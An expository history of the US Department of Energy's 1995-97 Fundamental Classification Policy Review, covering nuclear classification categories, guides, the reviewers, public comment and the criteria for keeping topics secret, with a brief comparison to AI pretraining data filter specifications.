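# The Department of Energy's Fundamental Classification Policy Review and the periodic revision of secrecy rules

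## Nuclear secrecy and the guides that define it

In February 1995, the US Department of Energy (DOE) began the Fundamental Classification Policy Review, an examination of American nuclear secrecy. DOE develops and produces the country's nuclear weapons and decides which facts about them, and about the plutonium and enriched uranium used in them, must stay secret. The Review covered these decisions topic by topic to determine which still served a purpose, and its final report is dated January 1997. According to DOE's *Annual Report on the Restricted Data Program* (2001), the Review was the first comprehensive review of its kind since 1946.

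The government classifies information by putting it under legal protection at one of three levels. The release of Confidential information could damage national security, the release of Secret information could cause serious damage, and the release of Top Secret information could cause exceptionally grave damage. Readers need a security clearance at the right level and a "need to know" the information for their work. Declassifying information removes the protection.

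The law on nuclear secrecy is short and general, so DOE writes classification guides that apply it to particular facts. Each entry in a guide, called a topic, identifies an item of information and states whether it is classified and at what level.

### Four kinds of protected information

Most government secrets are classified under an executive order, which a president can replace without asking Congress. Nuclear secrets are classified mainly under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The Department of Energy (DOE) holds both kinds, along with nuclear information that is sensitive but unclassified. Its *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) distinguishes four categories of information.

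| Category | What it covers | What brings it under protection | Who can lift the protection, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons; production of plutonium and enriched uranium; use of those materials to produce energy | The Atomic Energy Act itself, from the moment the information exists | DOE, if publication carries no "undue risk to the common defense and security" |
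| Formerly Restricted Data | Mainly the military use of nuclear weapons | A joint decision by DOE and the Department of Defense to move it out of Restricted Data | Both departments together, if publication carries no "unreasonable risk" |
| National Security Information | Military plans, intelligence, foreign relations and other subjects that the executive order lists | The decision of an authorised official | The official who classified it or a designated senior one, once it no longer meets the order's standard |
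| Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) | Details of nuclear facilities and their security, and some declassified weapons information | A DOE designation under the Atomic Energy Act | A DOE controlling official, on finding that it no longer qualifies |

Unlike almost every other kind of government secret, Restricted Data is "born classified". Information that fits the statutory definition is secret as soon as it comes into being, without any official's decision. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) explains that DOE interprets this to include information with no connection to the government. Under that interpretation, a private researcher who worked out a fact about weapon design from published physics would have created a state secret. In a study finished in 1992, the Department of Energy (1993) acknowledged that this reach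 into private work was controversial, and described National Security Information, by contrast, as essentially "born unclassified".

An official who classifies National Security Information must also try to name a date or event that will end its classification. Restricted Data, by contrast, stays classified indefinitely unless an authorised DOE official expressly releases it, so a fact that no one reviews remains secret even if it no longer matters.

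Congress has relaxed the test for releasing nuclear information once. Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission (DOE's predecessor) could declassify only what it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the subject, reports that the Commission's second director of classification found this a hard conclusion to reach, since almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little. In 1954 Congress changed the test to whether publication would pose an "undue risk". DOE interpreted this as weighing the harm that might come from helping an adversary against the good that publication might do for science, industry, public health or foreign policy. Both the harm and the good change over time, so whether a topic passes the test can change even when the classification guide has not.

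Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. Inside the United States it is handled much like National Security Information, but the government can share it with another country only under a formal agreement. DOE and the Department of Defense must decide jointly whether to declassify it, which can be difficult in practice. By 1995 DOE had released the complete list of past American nuclear tests, but the National Research Council noted that the two departments had not agreed on releasing the yields (the explosive force) of those after 1962. Under the Act, the President resolves such disagreements.

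Congress created UCNI in 1981 by adding a section to the Act that mainly concerned information useful to terrorists. UCNI is unclassified, so people need no security clearance to see it, but DOE may not release it to the general public. Critics whom DOE interviewed for its 1992 study thought the category was vague and suspected that its main use was to frustrate Freedom of Information Act requests. Another category, which is classified, covers the nuclear programmes of other countries. It received its own name, Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information, only in 2010, according to DOE's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018).

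### How a rule reaches a document

At the top of DOE's system, a single policy guide states in general terms what the department protects and why. Programme guides beneath it apply the policy to a line of work that involves several sites or another agency. At the next level, DOE field offices and the contractors who run its laboratories and plants write local guides for the details of their own work, subject to DOE approval. At the bottom, an authorised classifier reads a document, finds the guide topics that apply to it and marks it accordingly.

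In the mid-1990s the system had more than 50 headquarters guides and about 800 local ones. The National Research Council counted some 880 guides in all and about 5,000 people at DOE and its contractors with authority to classify. It added that experts have a working knowledge of what is secret in their own field and no doubt mark many documents without consulting the guide in detail. A change of policy therefore requires revising the guides at each level and then changing the habits of the people who classify documents.

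An invented topic, for a site with nothing worth stealing, shows the form:

Under Topic 12.3, the date of the next repainting of the perimeter fence is Confidential National Security Information until work begins, but the fact that the site repaints its fence every few years is unclassified.

The topic identifies one fact, gives it a level and a category, specifies when the secrecy ends, and distinguishes the fact from a related one that anyone may publish. The classifier must still use judgement. Suppose an order for 400 litres of green paint includes a delivery date but does not mention the fence. Two careful classifiers might disagree about whether the order reveals the date of the repainting. Now suppose the painting contractor announces the job in the local newspaper. The topic no longer protects anything, but it stays in the guide, and the classifier must follow it until somebody revises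 it.

Real entries show the same mixture of plain statements and conditions. The Department of Energy's *Drawing Back the Curtain of Secrecy* (1999) lists declassification decisions since 1946, in the original wording as far as possible. In the first year, the authorities released methods of applied mathematics, but only "if illustrated on declassified subjects". Two years later, they released pure and applied mathematics generally, provided that it did not reveal something classified for other reasons. The second version frees far more but is harder to apply, because the reader has to know what those other reasons might be.

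Classification guides cover information, but the public requests documents. When DOE declassifies a fact, it may release that fact wherever it occurs, but a report that contains the fact stays closed until a reviewer has removed everything that is still secret. DOE's marking practice made this review harder, because it generally gave a whole document the level of its most sensitive content without showing which parts were classified at that level. The markings on old documents also did not change when the guides did. A report correctly marked in 1960 kept its stamp in 1990, even if every fact in it had since been declassified, until someone reviewed it again.

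### How the lines drifted

Scientists who had helped build the bomb wrote the first nuclear guide. In November 1945, General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime Manhattan Project, was receiving many requests from researchers and companies that wanted to publish their work. He asked Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser and dean of the graduate school at the California Institute of Technology, to draft a policy. Tolman assembled a committee of seven scientists, including himself, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. They sorted a list of topics covering the project's six main activities into three groups: topics for immediate release, topics for possible release, and topics to withhold.

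Quist lists the criteria they used, eight for release and three against. Six of the eight concerned advancing science and technology, both military and civil, and the other two covered information that outsiders already knew or could easily work out. The three against release were harm to military security, to the American position in international talks, and to patents. President Truman approved the policy, and the resulting guide was dated 30 March 1946.

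The committee wrote that the relative importance of its criteria would change as people gained experience with declassification, general knowledge grew, the technology advanced, and the international situation and government policy developed. It also doubted that secrecy about science was beneficial in the long run. The members thought close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but that it would weaken the country perhaps twenty years on.

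Within months, a dispute arose over how to interpret the guide. The Army at first applied it rigidly and refused to allow publication of anything the text did not specifically call unclassified. Several scientists objected that they had meant the guide as broad guidance, with the details left to expert reviewers, and the Army gave way. American, British and Canadian officials met in November 1947 to discuss revisions, and a new guide followed in March 1948.

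For more than four decades after that, classification policy changed mostly piecemeal. According to the Department of Energy's annual report for 2000, the government declassified basic science up to the mid-1950s and information with commercial uses in the later 1950s and the 1960s, but the Cold War kept much weapons information classified in the 1970s and 1980s. An operational need generally prompted each release. The Act had required a "continuous review" of Restricted Data and its guides since 1954, and the Department had a panel of scientists to advise on items that people submitted for declassification. Reviewing submitted items can lead to sensible decisions on each one, but it is much less likely to reveal topics that nobody submits or to show whether the separate decisions still form a consistent policy. In 1992 the Department concluded that its policy reflected "a succession of many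 major and minor declassification actions" more than any coherent judgement of present conditions.

DOE did not have a complete list of those declassification actions. To compile one for publication in June 1994, staff had to search half a century of files that three successive agencies had kept through reorganisations, relocations and complete changes of personnel. The search missed a series of bulletins issued between 1957 and 1966, and a later edition added many entries from them. News of a declassification had usually gone only to the classification officers who needed it, so the public seldom heard about it.

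Inertial confinement fusion shows how this way of working affected a contested subject. The technique uses powerful lasers or particle beams to make small pellets of fuel release energy by fusion, which also drives thermonuclear weapons. It might one day generate electricity, and it already helps weapons scientists study matter under extreme conditions. Experts disagreed about how far its technology overlapped with that of weapons and how much the overlap mattered. Research on the controlled thermonuclear reactor was declassified far more easily. In 1955 the government admitted only that it was interested and where the work was being done, but by 1959 it had declassified everything.

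The secrecy around laser fusion did not end all at once. In the late 1960s Keith Brueckner, a former weapons physicist, began filing patents on a version of the technique, and his filings led to the declassification of earlier secret work by John Nuckolls, according to the magazine Inverse. By 1992 the field's classification had been through at least eight major reviews, four of them in the previous two years, and the Department of Energy judged it the most contentious and resource-consuming classification issue since the programme began in the 1960s. Fusion researchers tended to favour release because they wanted to work with universities and foreign colleagues. People in the weapons programme generally resisted because they feared helping other countries build bombs.

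Despite eight reviews, DOE seems to have lacked a settled way to weigh the two arguments and reviewers who belonged to neither camp. The 1992 study suggested panels of senior experts with no direct part in the programmes. By the end of 1993, researchers abroad were publishing results that in many cases duplicated secret American ones, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994). Classifying the duplicated results no longer kept the knowledge from foreigners, but it still prevented American scientists from discussing their own work.

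### The Openness Initiative

Hazel O'Leary became Secretary of Energy in 1993 and found that the department's credibility was, in the words of Harvard's Belfer Center, "near zero". The department was responsible for cleaning up polluted weapons plants, and people living nearby had little reason to believe what it told them. On 7 December 1993, despite internal opposition, she announced the Openness Initiative, a programme to release information and reform classification. Its stated goal, according to the National Academies, was "to lift the veil of Cold War secrecy".

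DOE made the first disclosures the same day, revealing that the United States had conducted 204 secret nuclear tests, about a fifth of its total. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (1993) dates the tests to between 1963 and 1990 and reports that 36 of them accidentally released radioactive particles into the atmosphere. DOE also gave figures for its plutonium, including 33.5 metric tons then in its inventory, and for the mercury it had used in weapons production at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, some of which had escaped into a local stream.

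O'Leary (1993) said in *Openness*, the text of her speech that day, that DOE was also releasing 80 per cent of the information from its inertial confinement fusion experiments and withholding the rest because it might help someone trying to build a weapon. She wanted this split to serve as a benchmark for later releases to scientists. Her intent was clear enough, but the benchmark was of little use to classifiers because a percentage doesn't specify which information to protect in the next subject.

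O'Leary said in the speech that some 32 million pages awaited review, a stack she put at three miles, and that a request under the Freedom of Information Act took 18 months on average. DOE held 28 public meetings after the announcement, and more than 1,000 interested people and organisations responded. At a second press conference, on 27 June 1994, DOE announced 119 new declassification decisions, including the size and locations of the stockpile of highly enriched uranium, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE Hears Calls for Openness Loud and Clear*. These releases were large by earlier standards, but DOE had still selected them topic by topic, as before. At the June event O'Leary also committed DOE to a review of all its nuclear information, which became the Review.

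### Written definitions in AI training

Developers of artificial intelligence face a related problem when they decide what a model should not learn. A pretraining data filter removes selected text from the data on which developers first train an AI model. Its filter specification defines in writing what to remove, with examples and thresholds, and the filter applies it roughly as a classifier applies a guide. The comparison has limits, since a specification does not make anything secret and the excluded text may remain freely available elsewhere. But the Tolman Committee's reasons for expecting its criteria to change also apply to filters. Once specialist knowledge reaches textbooks, continuing to remove it deprives the model of useful material for little gain in safety. New techniques can also make a once harmless subject dangerous, and a filter using an old specification will not remove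 it. Developers also find documents that the filter removes or misses by mistake, and they then have to revise the specification.

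## Setting up the review: mandate, reviewers and public comment

The proposal to review every nuclear secret at once came from inside DOE, before O'Leary took office. In March 1990 the department's Under Secretary ordered a study of whether its classification policies would remain adequate over the coming decade. The order cited the end of the American nuclear monopoly, economic competition from abroad, arms control talks and the growing job of cleaning up the weapons plants. The resulting Classification Policy Study is dated 4 July 1992. Steven Aftergood, who directed the Federation of American Scientists' work on government secrecy, later thought it might be the most self-critical assessment of classification policy by any agency. *A Look Back at Secrecy Reform* (Aftergood 2010) also credits the study with laying the foundation for the Review.

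A four-person working group carried out the study for DOE's Office of Classification. They sent out questionnaires and draft issue papers, then consulted more than 200 people, mostly in interviews. They visited the weapons laboratories and Oak Ridge, and also talked to intelligence experts, congressional staff, 30 trade associations and groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union. The office that runs the Navy's reactor programme declined to take part, so the study does not include its views.

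The answers ranged from full support for the existing system to calls for DOE to tighten it or abandon it as an anachronism. Many agreed that the department classified too much but disagreed about what it should release. In Recommendation 7, the working group called for a top-to-bottom review of all information related to nuclear weapons, to determine what DOE should protect and what it still could protect. It did not try to settle individual topics itself.

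Weapon designers know best how much releasing information might help a foreign weapons programme, but they may know much less about how it could benefit science, industry or environmental clean-up. The Department of Energy therefore suggested adding experts in foreign policy, intelligence and worldwide research to the review, along with some "outsiders" from industry and universities who had no current connection with DOE or the government. It expected outsiders to improve the review and make the results more widely acceptable.

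Under the suggested arrangement, the Secretary would appoint a high-level group, perhaps based on an existing advisory board, to set general criteria and recommend policy. Working groups could handle the major subjects. DOE would then revise its policy after hearing from its own offices, the Department of Defense and the United Kingdom, and would repeat the process every few years.

The study also recommended estimating the cost of secrecy, for which few reliable figures existed. One came from the Air Force, which saved about $80 million a year by declassifying space shuttle flights that carried its research payloads. Until then, it had in effect been installing its own security system inside an otherwise open NASA programme.

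### The mandate

O'Leary first announced the review in December 1993. Congress endorsed it in a report on DOE's 1994 budget and asked for early completion. On 27 June 1994, Under Secretary Charles Curtis ordered the department to go ahead, but nearly eight months passed before he formally appointed someone to lead it.

On 13 February 1995 Curtis wrote to Albert Narath, the president of Sandia National Laboratories, one of DOE's three nuclear weapons laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Tasking* (1997) reproduces the letter and a memorandum of 28 February that describes the plan in more detail. Glen Otey, Sandia's director of strategic studies, became Narath's deputy. DOE's Office of Declassification organised the work, and a contractor helped with meetings and drafting.

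The memorandum's statement of purpose mentioned only the defence uses of nuclear technology, but a later paragraph included all information within DOE's responsibility. The reviewers adopted the broader scope, covering all four categories of protected information and how DOE used them together. If they had reviewed only Restricted Data, DOE could have declassified a topic and still withheld the same information as UCNI. DOE had already done something similar with plutonium extraction, declassifying nearly everything about the subject in the 1950s and later labelling newer developments UCNI.

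Narath's group had twelve months to produce an unclassified report, with a classified annex, that recommended changes and gave the reasons for them. Rewriting the guides was a separate task, expected in the memorandum to take several more years.

### The reviewers

An eleven-member steering group directed the work. It consisted of Narath, Otey, the chairs of the seven working groups, and one official each from DOE and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. O'Leary spoke at the group's first meeting, in Washington, followed by speakers from inside and outside the government. The steering group then wrote interim principles for deciding what should stay secret and divided the 50 or so headquarters guides among the working groups. All the groups met together on 2 May 1995 before starting their detailed research.

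Writing the principles before dividing up the guides gave the seven groups a common starting point. Otherwise each group might have developed its own idea of acceptable risk, and the steering group would have found the differences only when it tried to combine their reports.

The steering group also deliberately gave some working groups overlapping subjects. The contents of a plant's waste, for example, matter for production and clean-up, but they can also reveal which materials go into a weapon. A group that knew only about production could miss what the waste reveals, and a group of weapon designers might give too little weight to production and clean-up. Overlap takes extra time, because two groups may examine the same topic and disagree, but it reduces the risk that a topic will be reviewed only by people who understand half of the problem.

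Accounts of the Review differ on how many people took part. In his letter, Curtis planned for about 50 experts, "mostly" from the nuclear weapons complex, in seven groups of a chair and about six members each. *If in Doubt, Classify* (Aftergood, 2008) also gives 50. The final roster, in the Department of Energy's *Organization and Participants* (1997), lists 90 people, 85 of them in the working groups. The figure of 50 therefore seems to come from the plan, and accounts that give more than 80 professionals probably reflect the number who served. The roster also includes six people from DynMeridian, apparently the support contractor, whom some accounts may leave out.

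| Working group | People listed | From the three weapons laboratories | Chair's employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon Design | 10 | 7 | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| Weapon Science | 13 | 10 | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory |
| Weaponization | 16 | 10 | Sandia National Laboratories |
| Weapons Production and Military Use | 17 | 1 | DOE |
| Nuclear Materials Production | 11 | 5 | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
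| Military Reactors | 8 | 0 | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Safeguards and Security | 11 | 4 | Sandia National Laboratories |

One DOE official served on two groups, so the table counts him twice. Of the 85 people, 37 came from the weapons laboratories, and most of the others came from DOE itself, its production plants and the armed forces. The groups dealing with weapon design and weapon science, where mistakenly releasing information might do the most harm, drew most heavily on the laboratories.

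The way DOE chose the reviewers made this likely. It asked for nominations from its headquarters offices, the weapons laboratories, classification officers across its sites and the Department of Defense. The February memorandum said that members would also come from universities and industry, but the roster lists no one with a university affiliation. Apart from DynMeridian's staff, the working-group members from private companies worked for firms that operated DOE plants.

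### Public comment

DOE had been collecting opinions about secrecy since the start of the Openness Initiative, and it passed these to the reviewers in a database. It formally called for comments on the Review later, in a notice titled *Fundamental Review of Classification Policy* (1995) in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice appeared on 20 June, seven weeks after the working groups had begun their detailed research. DOE offered a questionnaire and a return envelope and asked for written comments by 5 July, about two weeks later.

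The notice gave late August as the tentative date for a public meeting, but on 12 July the Department of Energy (DOE) announced that the meeting would take place in Oakland, California, on 28 July. People could speak without registering in advance, though DOE warned that it might limit their time. DOE videotaped the Oakland meeting and the opening session in Washington so that reviewers who had not attended could watch them.

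DOE counted 768 comments. A letter that raised several subjects could count more than once, so the number of people who wrote was probably smaller. DOE's *Stakeholder Input* (1997) lists environmental organisations, peace groups, historians and veterans exposed to radiation among the contributors, along with the Central Intelligence Agency and the Department of Defense. About 31 per cent of the comments concerned access to information, including slow answers to Freedom of Information Act requests and the vagueness of UCNI. Many others dealt with matters outside the Review's remit, such as compensation for the subjects of radiation experiments.

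Some of the suggestions were sweeping, such as releasing everything more than 30 years old. Others were specific enough for a working group to act on. One commenter asked for some of the results of Halite/Centurion, a secret programme, because they would help scientists evaluate inertial confinement fusion and, in his view, would not help a country seeking the bomb. Another commenter questioned whether full disclosure of weapons information was wise after the World Trade Center and Oklahoma City bombings.

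Commenters generally agreed that details of weapon design should stay secret, and several wanted DOE to guard them more strictly while releasing much of the rest. The reviewers had concentrated on finding information to release, but they came to agree with this advice and drew up a list of topics that needed better protection. On this point at least, the final recommendations closely match the comments.

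DOE invited a second round of comments when the working groups had nearly finished. It released a draft report on 6 February 1996 and put it on the internet. A notice published two days later, the Department of Energy's *Fundamental Classification Policy Review* (1996), set a deadline of 29 February. Readers had about three weeks to comment on a year's work, and they could not see much of the reasoning because the arguments for keeping a weapons topic secret or releasing it were often classified themselves.

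Aftergood wrote in 2008 that DOE had sought public input at every stage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy System to Undergo "Thoughtful Scrutiny"* (2016) describes public input only at the beginning and the end, which fits the dates better. The public could suggest subjects and respond to conclusions, but in between, the working groups made their decisions in private.

One commenter also objected that seven groups were already examining particular subjects, when someone should first have taken a hard look at classification as a whole. The steering group's interim principles partly answered this complaint. But the steering group had written them before the June call for comments, so outsiders who responded to that call could not influence the principles with which the detailed work began.

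### The timetable

DOE counted the year from 16 March 1995, when O'Leary formally began the Review. The draft was ready in just under eleven months, and the February notice scheduled the final report for April 1996. In December, DOE's *Analysis of Declassification Efforts* (1996) still described the report as a draft under review by other agencies. The final version is dated 15 January 1997, 22 months after the start. DOE issued the public version, without the classified material, in October 1997.

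Most of the delay therefore came after the working groups had produced their draft. The original plan called for consultation with the Department of Defense, the National Security Council and others after the report was complete, but set aside no time for it. The twelve-month limit was realistic for the experts' work but much too short for the whole process.

At least one commenter feared that finishing the review in March 1996, in the middle of a presidential campaign, would guarantee "that nothing positive will happen", and asked DOE to finish by November 1995. The final report came out after the election. By late February 1997 Curtis was signing letters as Acting Secretary, so much of the work of carrying out the recommendations fell to people other than the Secretary who had asked for them.

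### Insiders and outsiders

The choice of reviewers drew some of the sharpest public criticism. One commenter complained that "the fox is guarding the chickens at DOE", and another was baffled that the team seemed limited to the people with the largest stake in keeping documents secret. Several wanted private citizens in the working groups.

The Department of Energy selected only reviewers with the necessary security clearances because they had to discuss other secret facts to decide whether a fact about weapons was still sensitive. Members of the public without clearances could not have followed or joined these discussions. The reviewers also needed to know the subject well enough to distinguish dangerous details from embarrassing ones.

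This argument supports using cleared reviewers, but DOE did not need to take nearly all of them from its own complex and the armed forces. A retired weapons scientist or a professor who advised the government might have held a clearance, or been able to get one, without working for a programme whose secrets were under review. The 1992 working group had recommended outsiders of roughly this kind, and DOE's plan had mentioned universities.

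In July 1995 the National Research Council recommended an Information Policy Advisory Board to give DOE independent advice from people with clearances. The Secretary would appoint experienced people from outside the department to represent the main groups with an interest in classification policy, and they would report to the Under Secretary. The board could join secret discussions during the Review and continue afterwards, advising on which documents to declassify first and on disputed decisions. Its recommendations would be public but would not bind the department.

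The Council thought a board would improve on public meetings because its members could discuss a problem with DOE continuously and in detail, and could see evidence that uncleared commenters could not. The Council also wanted DOE to finish a public guide, released in draft in June 1994, explaining the boundary between classified and unclassified information. Much of the information about that boundary was itself secret, so people who wanted to propose a change often could not find out the current rule.

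The working groups had already been at work for more than two months when the Council finished its report proposing the board. DOE passed the report to them along with the other public comments. The Council expected the board to take some time to set up and advised DOE to collect outside suggestions in the meantime. The Review's roster lists no such board, and DOE's Openness Advisory Panel came later.

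Aftergood, a persistent advocate of less secrecy, nevertheless defended the use of insiders. He argued in 2008 that agencies typically resist outside pressure, whereas an agency that leads its own reform may change the rules its staff follow. He thought officials were often best placed to make the final decisions and members of the public to explain what information they needed. Insiders such as weapons scientists also had reasons to want some of their work published, since colleagues elsewhere could then recognise what they had achieved.

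The results give this argument some support. In December 1996 DOE estimated that the recommendations could reduce the areas of classified nuclear information by more than 20 per cent, if other agencies agreed. Reviewers determined to protect every secret would hardly have proposed that. But the estimate does not show whether a more independent group would have released more or chosen different topics. It also could not reassure critics who suspected the reviewers of self-interest, because those critics could not examine the classified reasons for what stayed secret. A few outsiders with security clearances in each group could have told the public whether those reasons seemed sound, at little cost compared with the rest of the review.

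### The naval reactor review

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, which DOE and the Navy run jointly, had already begun reviewing its own secrets when Narath's group started. A single guide of about 600 topics governed the whole program. The Military Reactors Working Group therefore did not review that guide, but it talked to the naval reviewers and exchanged draft reports with them.

The naval reviewers used a more formal method than the one DOE described for its working groups. Two laboratories that design naval reactors, Knolls and Bettis, each examined every topic in the guide and reached their own conclusions. They then compared these with the existing rule, exchanged results and held conferences until they agreed. Headquarters staff did a similar review separately. The programme's division directors compared the headquarters and laboratory proposals and debated each difference until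 they reached a consensus. The programme's director made the final decision.

Suppose both laboratories and headquarters had considered a hypothetical topic on the colour of a pump housing. If all three proposed releasing it, the directors could move on quickly. If Knolls wanted to keep it secret and Bettis did not, one of them might know of a risk that the other had missed, or they might have read the same words differently. A committee that discusses a topic from the start can easily overlook such a disagreement, because members hear one another's opinions before forming their own. Judging the topic separately first reveals the disagreement while there is still time to find its cause.

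The method takes more work because several teams must consider every topic before a decision. This was manageable for a single guide of 600 topics. Applying the method to the thousands of topics in DOE's other guides within a year would have been much harder, though DOE could have used it for a sample or for the most disputed subjects.

Separate teams also do not guarantee an independent view. Knolls, Bettis and headquarters all belonged to the same programme, so they could share an assumption that none of them questioned. The naval review recommended 21 items for declassification or a lower level of secrecy, equal to about 3.5 per cent of the topics in the guide. Most of the guide may still have been sound, or all three teams may have been cautious in the same way. The Military Reactors Working Group read the draft and judged it consistent with the wider Review, but its eight members were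 government and military staff, including one from Naval Reactors.

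## The tests for keeping a topic secret

The working groups needed a rule for judging each topic, but the one they inherited was little help in hard cases. Under DOE's general policy guide, dated June 1993, officials had to balance four aims: supporting national defence and limiting the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling declassification; promoting peaceful uses of atomic energy; spreading information about the environment, safety and health; and transferring technology to American companies. The last three favoured release, but officials still needed to know how much commercial benefit, for example, would justify a given risk of helping a foreign weapons programme.

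### The nine criteria

DOE had a more detailed list of nine criteria for applying the Atomic Energy Act's "undue risk" test. The National Research Council reprinted the list in 1995.

| What the reviewer considers | What it usually favours |
|---|---|
| Benefit of release to the American programme, including commercial uses | Release |
| Help to a country developing a first nuclear weapon or improving existing ones | Secrecy |
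| Time and money needed to acquire the information | Secrecy, if the cost is high |
| Help in producing plutonium or enriched uranium | Secrecy |
| What researchers in the United States and elsewhere have already published | Release, if they have published a lot |
| Cost to the American programme of continued secrecy | Release |
| Effect on foreign relations, arms control talks and treaties | Either |
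| Any other effect on national security, such as helping an adversary counter American forces | Secrecy |
| Effect of continued secrecy on the credibility of DOE's classification programme | Release, if the secret seems pointless |

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, sorted most of these into risks and benefits in *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a chapter of his 1993 handbook on classification. Foreign relations and credibility appear on both sides. Staff may lose respect for a system that guards common knowledge, or for managers who release an important secret to save money. Quist added two benefits, the information's value to public discussion and its value to science in general. The National Research Council also wanted DOE to count public debate explicitly as a benefit.

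The criteria are a sensible checklist, but two reviewers could agree on every line of the table and still disagree about whether to keep a topic secret. Quist knew of only one case in which officials had quantified any of these judgements. In 1945 the leaders of the Manhattan Project set a test for what could go into the Smyth Report, the government's public account of how it built the bomb. They allowed publication of anything that 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

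Quist thought this test still suited DOE nearly half a century later. It is easy to apply, at least when the work is routine, but it measures only how much effort it takes to discover the information. Counting every brick in a large power station might take a team months, yet the result would be of no use to anyone. A reviewer therefore also has to ask what an adversary would gain from the information.

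### The Review's replacement

The reviewers recommended that DOE classify information only on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security and no other reason". Under this rule, an official must be able to name the risk and explain the judgement to someone else. A general sense that nuclear matters are sensitive is not enough. In a note to the final report, DOE added that people who want information released do not have to show a need for it or a benefit from it; the government has to establish the reason for secrecy.

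Quist had similarly argued that information probably should not be classified if officials could give only a vague reason for secrecy, or none. He drew on experience from the early and mid-1970s, when DOE and its predecessors made numerous mistakes while reviewing several million documents for declassification. DOE later began writing weapons guides that explained why particular information was secret. A written reason helps classifiers apply a topic consistently and lets others spot bad reasoning. Later reviewers can also use it to see what would have to change before DOE could release the information.

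The rule was one of 11 general principles. Another prohibited officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, to prevent embarrassment or to restrain competition. The presidential order on National Security Information already contained much the same prohibition. A principle on environmental, safety and health information went further by allowing DOE to keep it secret only when national security clearly outweighed the public's need to know.

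Other general principles concerned how DOE should run the system. The department had to tell the public the truth promptly, honour treaties and state its policy in terms the public could understand. Every guide had to follow from that policy and leave no doubt about what was secret. DOE also had to review the policy and the guides periodically. Under the last three principles, it was to avoid releasing information too readily because it had leaked, was old or rested on public science.

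Ten more principles applied to particular subjects. On weapons, DOE was to concentrate on information that could "materially" advance the aims of terrorists, saboteurs or proliferators (countries trying to acquire nuclear weapons), help someone "significantly" improve a weapon, or expose a significant weakness in American weapons. Basic science would stay open unless officials had a "compelling" reason to believe that disclosure would significantly help someone gain or improve a nuclear capability. DOE had to classify anything that could materially help a proliferator produce plutonium or enriched uranium. It could relax secrecy about retired military reactors, protecting only information that also applied to current programmes.

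The tests depend heavily on words such as "materially" and "significantly", which rule out secrecy for facts that would give an adversary only trivial help but do not set a threshold. Experts might still disagree about whether a fact would save a foreign programme a week or a year, or whether a year is long enough to matter. The new rule at least focuses the argument on who would gain from a release and by how much.

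Outsiders could check DOE's reasons for keeping a topic secret only if the department published them. The National Research Council wanted the department's public guide to explain why each area stayed secret, including how officials had applied the cost and benefit criteria. It thought this would take little extra work, since the reviewers had to prepare their reasons anyway.

### How long secrecy can last

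A risk justifies secrecy only if secrecy can reduce it. The reviewers used the term "protectability" for the ability to shield information from potential adversaries. They took their account of it from Quist, who drew on a 1945 article by the physicist Louis Ridenour. Quist's chapter *Subjective and Objective Secrets* distinguishes information that results from someone's decision from scientific and technical information, which others can discover.

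Subjective information is the product of a decision. In 1946, Ridenour gave a Senate committee the example of a number he was thinking of, which the senators could not find out unless he told them. Military plans and shipment dates are similar. Such secrets are easy to steal because they fit into a few words that anyone can understand, but their owner can often change them after a leak. Most also expire when the planned event takes place, so an official can decide in advance when the secrecy will end.

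Scientific information consists of facts of nature, such as the temperature at which water boils on top of a particular mountain. A government could refuse to publish the figure, but anyone could carry a kettle and a thermometer up the mountain and measure it. The government cannot change the figure if it leaks, and can keep it secret only until someone else measures it. Classifiers therefore have to keep track of outside research.

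The Department of Energy noted that some scientific facts are easier to protect than this suggests. Other countries could in theory discover what the United States learned from nuclear tests, but perhaps not for a long time. A breakthrough may also stay secret longer than the next step in an established line of research.

Technical information is a way of making or doing something, such as the recipe for a soft drink. A rival might never work out the original recipe but could invent a different one that tastes just as good. It is therefore hard to predict how long a technical secret will last. Methodical researchers may spend years without finding a particular process, while a clever competitor achieves the same result cheaply by another method. Technical secrets also usually have to be shared widely, because the people who design, make and use a weapon all need to know them.

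Experts have disagreed about how long these secrets can last. Quist cites a 1970 Defense Science Board task force that thought classified information was unlikely to remain secure for five years and might well become known within one. Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research in the Second World War, rejected such claims and pointed to a submarine detection method that had stayed secret for years. Both could be right about different information, since the task force's estimate would be a poor guide to a secret that only a few people knew and no one else was looking for.

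Quist tried to estimate the chance of a leak more systematically. His formula combines the number of people who know the secret, how many messages each of them sends, how many copies circulate, how many unauthorised people receive each message and how likely one of them is to pass it to an adversary. In most cases the estimated risk rises in proportion to the number of people who know the secret. For conversations that outsiders might overhear, it also depends on the square of that number, because each new person can talk to everyone already on the project. Going from 10 people to 20 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

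The formula is better for finding weak points than for predicting dates because its inputs are hard to measure. Quist's calculations suggested that conversations between project workers in unsecured places were a major source of leaks. Reducing the number of people who know a secret may therefore protect it more than raising its classification level.

Even temporary secrecy can be useful. According to the Department of Energy's *Classification Policy Study* (1992), secrecy cannot prevent the spread of nuclear weapons but can allow time for political solutions. Quist gives the examples of Brazil and South Africa, where American secrecy and other controls delayed uranium enrichment programmes. The delay is said to have given politicians who opposed nuclear weapons time to gain power and end the programmes. It is hard to know how much of the delay came from secrecy rather than from other measures,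 such as export controls.

### The burden of proof

In *Rethinking Classification*, a commission that Congress created in 1994 to study government secrecy argued for more attention to the initial decision whether to classify information. No official makes that decision for Restricted Data, so anyone who wants such information released has to justify releasing it.

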